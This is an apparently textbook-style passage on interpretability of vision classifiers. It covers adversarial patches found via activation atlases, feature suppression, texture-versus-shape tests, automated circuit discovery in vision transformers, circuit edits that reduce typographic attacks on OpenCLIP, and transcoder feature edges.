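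The sign of a single weight to a logit means little. Subtracting 1 from the triangle's weights to every class would lower all the logits by the same amount and leave every probability unchanged, but the triangle's weight to "grey whale" would become −0.5, as if the triangle inhibited that class. Logits lack the fixed reference point that neurons inside the network have, where the ReLU cuts off each neuron's sum at zero, so whether a feature works for or against a class depends on the rival class it is compared with.

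The formula is exact for features that feed the logits directly. For earlier features, a researcher can estimate the same quantity by attributing the difference between the two logits to them.

### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

In 2019, researchers used differences of this kind to find patches that fool InceptionV1. Their tool was the activation atlas, a map of what a layer responds to across a large number of pictures. They built it much like an attribution atlas, but grouped pictures by activation instead of attribution:

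1. Run a million random ImageNet pictures through the network and record the layer's activations at one random position in each.
2. Estimate how much each of these activation vectors adds to or subtracts from every logit.
3. Arrange the vectors on a flat map so that similar ones are close together.
4. Average the vectors in each cell of the map, draw the average by feature visualization, and label the cell with the class it supports most.

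A feature that supports one class can support a rival class even more. In an atlas of the layer mixed4d, the cells that contribute to "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The window cells contribute strongly to "fireboat" but even more strongly to "streetcar", so windows favour "streetcar" over "fireboat". The background also helps distinguish the two classes, since fireboats usually have water behind them and streetcars have buildings.

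To compare two classes, the researchers kept the cells that mattered to those classes and set each cell's horizontal position by the difference between its attributions to the two. On the map for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one cell on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to both the stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. In the last module, mixed5b, its strongest attributions were to several kinds of ball, above all "baseball".

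This suggested that a baseball might make a whale look like a shark to the network. The researchers pasted a picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Invented logits show how one patch can produce both changes:

| Picture | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Answer |
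|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 8 | 7 | 1 | Grey whale |
| Small baseball | 8 | 8.5 | 6 | Great white shark |
| Large baseball | 8 | 10 | 11 | Baseball |

The patch always supports "baseball" most, but that logit starts far behind. The shark's logit starts close to the whale's, which never changes, so a small increase is enough to put the shark ahead.

The team also compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver". The comparison suggested that the network used its steam locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks, so they added something round and metallic to a photograph of a snorkeller. For "frying pan" and "wok", they added noodles to a photograph of a frying pan. The noodles lowered the "frying pan" score less, as expected from the atlas, where the noodle cells were closer to the middle and so had a smaller difference in attribution.

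In a broader test, the researchers tried ten patches per comparison on 1,000 ImageNet training pictures of the original class. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the intended rival in about two out of five pictures. The rate rose to about one in two when the researchers chose the most effective patch size and corner for each picture. A patch might succeed just by hiding the whale, so they compared each one with a patch of random noise.

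The baseball is good evidence for the method because the researchers used the atlas to predict its effect before testing it. The success rates are weaker evidence about classifiers in general, because the researchers chose the comparisons by hand, tested one network, and noted that many comparisons reveal no such patch. They also didn't remove the stitching detector from the network and repeat the test. If that detector is the cause, removing it should stop the baseball from changing the network's answer from whale to shark.

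### Suppressing the leading feature

A patch changes the classifier's prediction by increasing support for a rival class. Researchers can also suppress a feature that supports the current prediction and see which class replaces it.

In a 2025 demonstration, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on a late layer of CLIP, a vision transformer that learned to match pictures with captions. A separate linear classifier used CLIP's activations to name bird species. The researchers selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay and found an active feature whose most strongly activating pictures showed blue feathers. When they reduced that feature, the classifier's answer changed from "blue jay" to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue plumage.

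The new answer makes sense, which supports the label "blue feathers". If the two birds share most of their other features, those features nearly cancel in the difference between their scores, and blue plumage decides between them. The answer can therefore change without the edit adding any evidence for a nutcracker. The same researchers suppressed a "sand" feature in another model, which labels every part of a picture, and the labels for the sandy areas changed to "earth, ground" and "water". These are individual examples, so they show that such edits can work but not how often.

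Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, tested edits on a whole set of pictures. The main network was a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette, which has ten ImageNet classes. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 activations that feed the logits and found one dominant feature for most classes. To suppress a feature, Flovik changed the weight from each neuron j to each class i:

w′(i, j) = w(i, j) · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|).

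Here cⱼ is neuron j's entry in the feature's direction, and α is the strength of the edit. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature. The factor is the same for every class, so the edit has the same effect as reducing the neurons' activations. It also weakens any other feature that uses those neurons.

One test picture contained both a church and a golf ball, and the network classified it as "church". Either suppressing the church feature or strengthening the golf-ball feature changed the classification to "golf ball". On the full test set, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other classes. A vision transformer gave similar results. The features separated classes less cleanly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures. One feature there responded to babies, boys and girls, and strong edits did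 more damage to classes other than the target.

A less dominant "tower" feature in the Imagenette network responded to churches and to old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed accuracy on churches, probably because churches have other distinctive features, such as steeples and stained glass. Suppressing the feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, while strengthening it had the opposite effect. Flovik concludes that the tower feature inhibits the "chain saw" class.

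Suppressing the tower feature could improve accuracy on chain saws even if the feature doesn't inhibit that class. Suppose the network mistakes a few chain saws for petrol pumps because something upright in the picture activates the feature. Suppressing it lowers the logit for "petrol pump", so "chain saw" becomes the top prediction even if its own logit stays the same. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this competition from inhibition. Comparing the feature's effect on "chain saw" with its effect on all the other classes would show whether it inhibits "chain saw" in particular or just supports a rival class.

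### How much suppression a class can take

Flovik also measured how strongly each class relies on its main feature. Accuracy on a class typically stays stable as α increases and then drops sharply. For a single picture, Flovik defines the critical threshold as the value of α at which the correct class's logit, leaving out its bias, reaches zero:

Σⱼ w(i, j) · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|) · xⱼ = 0,

where xⱼ is the activation of neuron j. As long as no factor has been cut off at zero, the solution is

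α_crit = Σⱼ w(i, j) · xⱼ / Σⱼ |cⱼ| · w(i, j) · xⱼ.

The numerator is the logit before the edit, and the denominator is how fast it falls as α increases. A low threshold means the class depends heavily on those neurons.

The prediction usually changes when a rival class's logit overtakes the correct class's, rather than when the correct class's logit reaches zero. Suppose the correct class's logit is 6 − 2α and its closest rival's is 3 − 0.5α. The rival overtakes at α = 2, when both logits are 2, but the correct class's logit doesn't reach zero until α = 3. Flovik therefore also reports the strength at which accuracy on a class falls to 50%. In ResNet-18 this was close to the critical threshold. In the vision transformer the two were further apart, which Flovik suspects is partly because its logits are closer together, so a smaller change lets a rival overtake.

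The 50% point is the better measure, because zero has no special meaning for a logit. Adding the same list of weights to every class would not change any prediction, before or after the edit, but could move the critical threshold a long way. The 50% point is still hard to compare between classes, because nothing in the autoencoder's training fixes the length of a feature's direction, and doubling every cⱼ halves the α needed for the same edit. A class with a low threshold may rely heavily on its main feature, or that feature may have a longer direction.

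Ten autoencoders with different starting points produced nearly identical curves for the church class, but retraining the classifier changed which classes were hard to suppress. Flovik could suppress every class with moderate edits after fine-tuning with batches of 8 to 16 pictures, but could fully suppress only some classes after fine-tuning with batches of 64 to 128. Flovik suspects that large batches lead to more entangled features. The thresholds are therefore specific to one trained network and one set of learned features.

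### Texture against shape

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and other researchers made pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in the texture of clocks. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture, while people mostly named the shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks are inherently biased towards texture.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the experiment doesn't support this conclusion because of three details of its design. The texture also carried colours and pieces of outline from its class. It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it. People answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

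They also argue that a feature can win every conflict without being necessary. Suppose shape adds 3 to the logit of its class, texture adds 4, and no other class gets more than 2. When shape and texture support different classes, texture always wins by 4 to 3, so the network looks completely biased towards texture. In an ordinary photograph, shape and texture support the same class and either is enough to beat the rest, so removing texture would cause no errors.

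Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested networks and 20 people on 50 pictures from each of 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape too. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its category from a list of names instead of icons.

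The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained:

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

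The basic ResNet50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Modern training, which includes more varied changes to the training pictures, more than doubled the accuracy that the same architecture retained when local shape was disrupted, so strong reliance on one cue isn't built into that architecture. But modern training didn't help every network, as EfficientNet still retained only 24% of its accuracy and MobileNetV3 only 22%.

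The comparison between the columns isn't entirely fair, because the edits aren't equally strong. In a separate check on 800 pictures, nearly the same smoothing filter left 52% of the original texture by the researchers' measure, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that depends on texture could therefore still do well on the smoothed pictures. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because smoothing away more texture would also have damaged shape.

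The shuffled pictures alone provide a stronger argument. By the same measure, shuffling preserves all the texture, yet the basic ResNet50 kept only about a quarter of its accuracy, so texture was clearly not enough for it. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which might confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. In a further experiment, they suppressed two cues at once, and networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

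The balance also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 on medical, aerial and satellite images, and found that colour mattered more in the medical images and texture mattered more in the aerial and satellite ones. The texture result makes sense because fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline. The 2019 experiment still shows which cue networks tend to follow when the two conflict in its particular pictures, but it no longer supports a general claim about what convolutional networks depend on.

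### Colour against digits

Suppressing a cue in the picture doesn't reveal which neurons respond to it. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, looked for such neurons in a small network trained on Colored-MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the training pictures, 90% of the low digits are red and 90% of the high digits are green. Colour is a shortcut, a feature that is easy to learn and usually gives the right answer but doesn't define the classes. A network that used only colour would be right on 90% of the training pictures.

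A red 7 puts the two features in conflict, since its shape supports "high" and its colour supports "low". Li and colleagues measure shortcut bias with pairs of pictures. For this task, their definition works out as

B = ½ · [P(same answer, given same colour and different digit groups) + P(different answers, given same digit group and different colours)].

A network that uses only the digit has B = 0, and one that uses only colour has B = 1.

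The network learned colour before the digit. Li and colleagues relate this order to how much the pictures vary along each feature. Differences between colour groups explained 25.4% of the pixel variance, compared with 16.6% for digit groups. Adding random noise to the pictures increased the shortcut bias, while training on smaller batches reduced it.

To find the neurons, Li and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and replaced its last set of weights. They trained one new set to predict the digit group and another to predict the colour, with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the digit set used neurons 1, 10 and 27, and the colour set used only neuron 14. They take this as support for their assumption that separate subnetworks handle the two features.

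The result shows that the two features can be read from separate neurons, but other neurons may carry them too. If ten neurons responded to colour, the penalty would still favour using only one. The new weights also replace those that produced the network's actual answers, so they can't show how much neuron 14 contributed to a mistake on a red 7. Setting neuron 14 to zero in the original network and testing it on red 7s and green 2s would measure that directly. If colour depends on that neuron alone, the errors caused by colour should disappear.

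The paper's theory depends on the assumption of separate subnetworks. Li and colleagues treat each training picture as a player that can push the network towards the digit or towards colour, and they let the more successful choice spread. Under their assumptions, training on all pictures at once settles on colour, and training on small random batches settles on the digit. In an experiment, test accuracy was 97.10% with all pictures at once and 98.06% with batches of 128. Both figures are well above the 90% that colour alone would give, so both networks had learned a lot about the digits. If all the errors came from the roughly one picture in ten where colour and digit conflict, the error rates on those pictures would be about 29% and 19%, compared with 2.90% and 1.94% overall.

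### Why removing a subnetwork produced more deer

Removing part of a network can make it give one answer more often even if that part had not been suppressing the answer. *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive* (Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine, 2023) describes such a case.

Their network consists of 24 subnetworks with 32 units each. One central subnetwork exchanges signals with all the others, which have no direct connections to each other. The network is recurrent (it updates its activations repeatedly) and receives a CIFAR-10 picture one pixel at a time. After the last pixel, a linear layer computes the ten logits from the final activations, so the formula for the difference between two logits applies to this network too. It classified 62.59% of the test pictures correctly.

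When Ennis and colleagues removed subnetwork 18, the network never output "cat" or "dog" and classified most animals as "deer". When they removed subnetwork 9, the network largely stopped outputting "deer". Subnetwork 18 might therefore seem to carry a "not deer" signal that balances the support for "deer" from subnetwork 9.

But the extra deer could also be a result of lost support for cats and dogs. The test set has 1,000 pictures of each class, so when the network can no longer answer "cat" or "dog", those 2,000 pictures have to receive other answers. An invented cat picture shows that both explanations predict the same result for the first ablation but different results when the deer support is removed as well:

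| Parts removed | Cat | Dog | Deer | Aeroplane | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Cat |
| Support for cat and dog | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Deer |
| Support for cat, dog and deer | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Aeroplane |
| "Not deer" signal | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | Deer |
| "Not deer" signal and support for deer | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Cat |

If subnetwork 18 only opposed "deer", removing the support for "deer" too should make the network answer "cat" again. Ennis and colleagues removed both subnetworks and got a result like the one in the third row. The network still never answered "cat" or "dog", and it chose "airplane" more often. The number of "deer" answers returned to normal, but the network classified only 254 of the 1,000 deer correctly.

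More selective ablations supported the same explanation. Removing only the weights from subnetwork 18 to the logits mainly harmed recognition of cats and dogs, and removing those from subnetwork 9 harmed recognition of deer. Removing either subnetwork's internal weights had the same effects, but cutting off its direct input from the image did not. Ennis and colleagues infer that both subnetworks process signals from the central one, and they conclude that the extra "deer" answers came from the network's inability to predict cats and dogs.

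These results don't completely rule out a "not deer" signal, because subnetwork 18 could support cats and dogs and also oppose deer. Its contributions to the logits could settle this. Since the last layer is linear, each contribution is the sum of the subnetwork's final activations multiplied by their weights for that logit. A specific "not deer" signal would make the contribution to "deer" clearly lower than those to classes such as "frog" and "truck". Otherwise, these contributions should be similar.

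## Finding circuits automatically by testing components and connections

Ennis and colleagues could study the extra "deer" answers by removing subnetworks one at a time and in pairs because their network has only 24. Most networks have far too many parts for that, and reading weights by hand is no quicker. To trace the car circuit in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to find the car neuron in mixed4c, then looked up the three mixed4b neurons with the largest weights to it. Someone would have to repeat this for every concept and layer, and a large weight may not matter for the pictures being studied. Kernel pruning automates the search for a single feature. Other programs start from a picture, a concept or a class.

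### Choosing neurons by their influence

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, select a fixed number of neurons, k, in each layer. They score the influence of neuron m on neuron n in the next layer as

|aₘ| · ∂‖n‖/∂aₘ,

where aₘ is the activation of m and ‖n‖ is the overall size of n's activations. They average the score over pictures of a concept and then build the circuit:

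1. In the first layer, choose the k neurons with the highest total influence on the next layer.
2. In each later layer, choose the k neurons that the neurons already chosen influence most.
3. Go back and forth through the layers, choosing again each time, until the selection stops changing.

With 100 photographs of cars and k = 5, this method found all four neurons of the hand-traced car circuit, along with other neurons that respond to cars.

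Rajaram and colleagues tested the method on a network where they knew which concepts it needed. They retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that combine two ImageNet photographs, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, with each of the 20 classes being one such pair. They then found a circuit for each single concept. When they cut the connections between the circuit's first two layers, accuracy fell on the classes that included the concept. Cutting circuits made of random neurons, or of the neurons with the largest weights, had almost no effect. Cutting circuits made of the most active neurons lowered accuracy more, but not as much as cutting circuits chosen by influence.

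After the researchers cut the sports car circuit, the network no longer recognized sports cars but still recognized loafers. When shown a picture of both, it was about equally likely to choose any class that included a loafer. Accuracy on classes without the removed concept also rose slightly, because the network no longer mistook their images for classes that included it.

The same method can find neurons that respond to written words. CLIP often labels a red traffic light as green if someone adds text that says so. Rajaram and colleagues used 50 pictures to find a text circuit and removed it, which raised accuracy on such pictures from 3% to 87%, where guessing between the two colours would give 50%. They tried three layers and a range of circuit sizes, so the best result may somewhat overstate how well the method works. They see the fixed number of neurons per layer as the method's main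 limitation, since a concept may need two neurons in one layer and twenty in another.

### Linking neurons that share pictures

Kwon and colleagues let the size of a circuit vary and find several circuits for one picture. They start from neurons whose activation on that picture is in the top 1% compared with other pictures. From each of these they work forwards, linking an earlier neuron s to a later neuron t if two scores are high enough:

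sensitivity = max(0, t − t′)

overlap = (pictures in the top lists of both s and t) / (pictures in the top list of s).

Here t′ is the later neuron's activation after s is set to zero. The researchers divide each sensitivity by the total for all later neurons and keep only unusually large values. The overlap must be above the layer's average.

The second condition removes strong links that make no sense to a person, but it can also remove real ones. A curve detector may help detect dog heads even if the photographs with the clearest curves show clocks. The resulting circuits are therefore biased towards chains of neurons that respond to similar things, and away from chains that build something new from simpler parts.

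To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed all the neurons in a picture's circuits and measured the drop in the logit. They compared this with removing the same number of neurons, chosen either at random or only from outside the circuits. The table shows average logits for 100 ImageNet pictures.

| Network | Full network | Without circuits | Without random neurons | Without neurons outside circuits |
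|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain important neurons, but the search starts from highly active neurons, and removing those would probably do more damage than removing random ones even if the links were wrong. A fairer control would remove the same number of neurons, chosen from the most active. In a separate test on the last block of ResNet-50, removing the strongest links first lowered performance, though removing links chosen by Rajaram and colleagues' method lowered it slightly more.

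### Connections through a shared sum

Both methods link neurons in neighbouring layers. In a vision transformer, a component can also directly affect another one many layers later. Attention in each layer consists of several independent heads, and each head adds its output to the running sum, as the MLP does. Every later component takes this sum as input, so the last MLP's input includes the output of heads in the first layer. An analyst therefore has to consider a connection from every component to every later one.

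The number of connections grows quickly. The transformer ViT-B has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP, so every layer adds 13 outputs to the sum. Counting the original input too, the heads in layer l can read 1 + 13(l − 1) outputs. The MLP comes after the heads in its own layer and can read 13l, while the logits can read all 157. If each head has its own connections, the total is

12 × 870 + 1,014 + 157 = 11,611,

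where 870 and 1,014 are the sums over the 12 layers for one head per layer and for the MLPs.

Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), the search method in *Seeing Through Circuits*, reduces this number by treating the input to all the heads in a layer as one node. The same count then gives 870 + 1,014 + 157 = 2,041 connections. The heads still have separate outputs, but a circuit can no longer show which head in a layer uses a particular input.

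### How Vi-CD works

Vi-CD adapts a search that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed for language models. For a small numerical task in GPT-2, the original search kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. To find a circuit for zebras in an image classifier, Vi-CD follows these steps:

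1. Take 128 photographs of zebras that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make a second version of each photograph. Segmentation marks the pixels that belong to the zebra, and an inpainting model fills them with plausible background.
3. Run the network on both versions and store what each component adds to the running sum. The values from the original are called clean, and those from the version without a zebra are called corrupted.
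4. Start with every connection in the circuit. Working back from the logits, replace the clean value on one connection with the corrupted one.
5. If this hardly changes the logit for "zebra", leave the corrupted value in place. Otherwise, restore the clean one.
6. Repeat until every connection has had its turn. The connections that still carry clean values form the circuit.

During the search, component v receives

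Σᵤ [i(u, v) · clean output of u + (1 − i(u, v)) · corrupted output of u],

where i(u, v) is 1 if the connection from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Because this swap affects one connection at a time, a head can send clean information to one component and corrupted information to another.

Unlike setting values to zero, inpainting produces a corrupted run that still resembles a run on a real photograph. It also leaves the background unchanged, so a connection that carries only information about grass has nearly the same value in both versions and is left out of the circuit. This helps the researchers isolate the computation that recognises the object, but if the network partly relies on grass to recognise zebras, the circuit will not show that.

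### Small circuits and a lenient test

The researchers tested Vi-CD on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They measured faithfulness by how often the network still recognised the class when only the circuit carried clean values. In ViT-B, accuracy was nearly perfect with less than 10% of the connections (about 200 by the count above). The strongest rival method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients averaged over several steps, needed circuits about ten times as large for similar accuracy. A simpler gradient method did little better than removing connections at random. The pattern was similar in OpenCLIP.

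According to the paper's main text, the researchers extracted circuits for every ImageNet class, but the appendix lists search thresholds for only 20 classes, 12 of them animals. The researchers set these thresholds so that the circuits kept over 80% of the original performance. Testing connections one by one is much slower than estimating their effects from gradients.

The accuracy test uses only pictures of the circuit's own class. It shows that the circuit carries enough information to identify a zebra when there is one, but not that it would reject a horse. The paper's definition of faithfulness is also one-sided:

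performance of the full network − performance of the circuit ≤ ε.

A circuit that recognises more zebras than the full network easily passes a test of zebra recognition, even though it behaves differently from the network. A harder test is to combine the circuits for two classes and check whether the combined circuit can tell the classes apart. The researchers tested pairs from ten classes and report that the combined circuits could distinguish them without further training.

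Circuits for similar classes shared more connections. The circuit for one corgi breed overlapped most with the circuit for another, and the "revolver" circuit overlapped most with the circuits for rifles. This suggests that the circuits reflect something about the classes. The overlap doesn't show what information each connection carries, but tracing learned features is one way to find out.

Repeated searches for the same class, each with a new sample of 128 photographs, gave circuits with an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, and connections from attention heads varied most. The researchers attribute the differences to several partly overlapping routes that perform the same function. Some of the variation is probably noise from the choice of photographs, because the overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 to 128.

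### Using a circuit to resist written words

The researchers also looked for circuits that let written words mislead OpenCLIP. They treated the photograph with added text as the clean version and the plain photograph as the corrupted one, so the search kept connections that carried the effect of the text. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalised outputs on the two versions, which gave a direction v. They then changed the output h at each position to

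h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = h·v / ‖v‖².

With α = 1, this edit removes the part of h that points in the text direction, and leaves h unchanged if h points away from it. The table gives average percentages before and after the edit for 13 words, such as "orange", that fooled the model often enough to be useful.

| Added text | Attack success | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
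| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Words along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The researchers chose α to reduce attack success by 90%, so the first column mainly shows that such a reduction is possible. The accuracy columns show a small drop for text on the picture itself and a larger one for text along the border. When the researchers edited the same number of connections outside the circuit, attack success did not fall until accuracy had collapsed. This is good evidence that the search found connections that matter for the attack.

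In a second experiment, the effect of editing was less specific to the circuit. Adding words about danger to captions made OpenCLIP wrongly match harmless pictures with the altered captions at a rate of 11.68%. Editing along the circuit for "rifle" cut the rate to 4.86%, but editing along random connections also cut it, to 8.79%. About two fifths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the right circuit.

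### What happens to parts that lower the right logit

A full explanation of "zebra" should include whatever lowers its logit, such as features that support "horse" and inhibit "zebra". Whether a search finds these parts depends on how it scores them:

| Search | Score | Part that lowers the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | Size of activation times signed gradient | Gets a negative score and is unlikely to be chosen |
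| Kwon and colleagues | Fall in the later neuron, with rises set to zero | Gets no link |
| Conmy and colleagues, using the correct answer's lead | Loss of that lead | Dropped, because removing it helps |
| Conmy and colleagues, using all probabilities | Any change in the probabilities | Kept if the change is large enough |

Conmy and colleagues saw this in GPT-2. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that make the model less likely to complete a sentence with the correct name. A search designed to preserve the correct name's lead over the wrong one never recovered these heads, and one designed to preserve the full set of output probabilities recovered them only with very small thresholds.

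Vi-CD uses the target logit, but the paper doesn't specify whether a rise in that logit counts as a change. The main text and the appendix describe the threshold in opposite directions. If only falls count, the search will drop inhibitory connections, and the one-sided definition of faithfulness won't penalise the loss. The researchers also tried a version that compares all the probabilities, but evaluated the two versions by accuracy and circuit size, not by how much inhibition each kept.

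Removing a finished circuit can reveal inhibition even though the rule for linking neurons ignores it. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. When Kwon and colleagues silenced the circuit related to soccer balls, the logit for "schipperke" rose. Softmax competition doesn't change logits, so the ball features may have been inhibiting "schipperke". But this is one picture, and the researchers report only the correct class's logit, so silencing the circuit may have raised other logits too.

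### How two cancelling parts can both look unimportant

A test that removes components one at a time can find two that cancel each other, as long as it counts both rises and falls in the logit. Suppose the logit is 5 when one component adds 3 and another subtracts 3. Removing the first lowers the logit to 2, and removing the second raises it to 8.

The result changes if the second component reacts to the first. This can easily happen in a transformer, because later components read the output of earlier ones. In an invented example, head P detects stripes and adds 3 to the logit for "zebra". A later MLP, N, reads P's output and subtracts the same amount. The rest of the network contributes 5.

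| What the test removes | From P | From N | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +3 | −3 | 5 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| N | +3 | 0 | 8 |
| P and N | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the connection from P to the logit | 0 | −3 | 2 |

Suppose component P raises a logit by 3, and component N cancels this by lowering it by 3. Removing P has no effect, because N then has nothing to cancel. Removing N raises the logit, so a score that counts only decreases treats N as unimportant too. Both components are therefore left out of the circuit. Removing them together doesn't change the logit either. On another picture, where N is inactive, P could determine the classification.

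The last row shows an advantage of testing connections. N still receives P's output and subtracts 3, so the test shows P's direct contribution. But if the search counts only falls in the logit, it will still drop the connections from P to N and from N to the logit. The circuit then gives "zebra" a logit of 8 instead of 5.

A threshold inside the network can also hide inhibition from tests that remove one component at a time. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2 − A − B), and the inhibitors A and B are both 3. Removing either one leaves the sum at −1, so the other still keeps the neuron silent. Removing both raises the neuron's output to 2.

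*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses such backups as OR gates, in which either of two inputs is enough. It compares these with AND gates, which need all their inputs, and ADDER gates, which sum them. A search that starts from a clean run and inserts corrupted values can find all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates, but may miss some inputs to an OR gate. A search that starts from a corrupted run and inserts clean values finds all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates, but may miss some inputs to an AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches to tell the gates apart. A connection that only the first search finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only the second finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

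In the example with A and B, the second search would start with both inhibitors at zero and the neuron at 2. Restoring either inhibitor silences the neuron, so each one shows an effect. Vi-CD works in the first direction. If two connections back each other up, it can discard whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. Small differences between samples could change which one it keeps, which would explain some of the variation between its circuits. Even with both searches, a score that ignores rises would miss inhibition.

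### What a stability guarantee covers

*Seeing Through Circuits* cites the stability guarantee of Anani and colleagues, which comes from repeating a search on random subsets of the pictures, a form of randomized smoothing. If pᵤ is the probability that one of these searches selects part u, then:

- u is certified as in the circuit if pᵤ > τ;
- u is certified as out of it if 1 − pᵤ > τ;
- otherwise, the method makes no decision and leaves u out.

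If each picture has a probability p of deletion, these certified decisions hold for up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The main experiments on images use τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change to a set of 50 pictures. Raising p to 0.99 extends it to 59 changes, but would leave an average of half a picture per search. With 1,000 pictures instead of 50, about ten remain, and the circuits still outperformed uncertified ones.

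The researchers estimate pᵤ from 1,000 random subsets, and their guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence. The process takes only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search, because they calculate each picture's scores once and reuse them. Reusing scores wouldn't work directly for Vi-CD, because each of its decisions depends on the connections already removed.

The guarantee covers only whether a part stays in or out of the circuit. It doesn't show that the part affects the answer, that the circuit is faithful, or that a search on a completely new set of photographs would give the same result. It also doesn't correct bias in the search. If the scoring method always rejects inhibitory parts, the guarantee will still apply to their exclusion.

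Accuracy doesn't fill this gap either. On ImageNet, the full ResNet-101 recognised 78% of the pictures in the tested classes, ordinary circuits 83% and certified circuits 95%. On photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the figures were 7%, 60% and 94%. But the researchers tested each circuit only on its own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The researchers say larger circuits do worse partly because they include competing features. Removing those features makes the class easier to recognise, but it also removes part of the cause of the full network's mistakes.

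The ImageNet test also reused the pictures from the search, but the fooling photographs were new. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, certification raised the best accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

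## Following learned features through a vision transformer

Vi-CD can show that the MLP in a certain layer helps a vision transformer recognise zebras, but not which features that MLP adds to the running sum. A transcoder can show those features. It takes the same input as the MLP, activates a few features from a long list, and uses them to approximate the MLP's output.

### The arithmetic of an edge

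For an MLP input x, a transcoder computes

z = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where φ sets most entries of z to zero. Training reduces the squared error ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖². Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation a. Transcoders in later layers take the running sum as input, so an earlier feature s contributes

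A(s → t) = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

to a later feature t. The dot product dₛ · eₜ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It stays the same for every picture and can be positive or negative, while the activation aₛ changes from picture to picture.

In an invented example, the running sum has three entries, and a "zebra" feature has the encoder vector (1, 2, −1) and a bias of −0.2. The picture shows a van with painted stripes.

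| Earlier feature | Activation | Decoder vector | Weight to "zebra" | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | +3.0 |
| Wheels | 1 | (0, −0.5, 1.5) | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Grass | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |

The zebra feature's input is 3.0 − 2.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it barely fires. Without the wheels, the input would be 2.8. Grass has a positive weight but contributes nothing, because the picture contains no grass.

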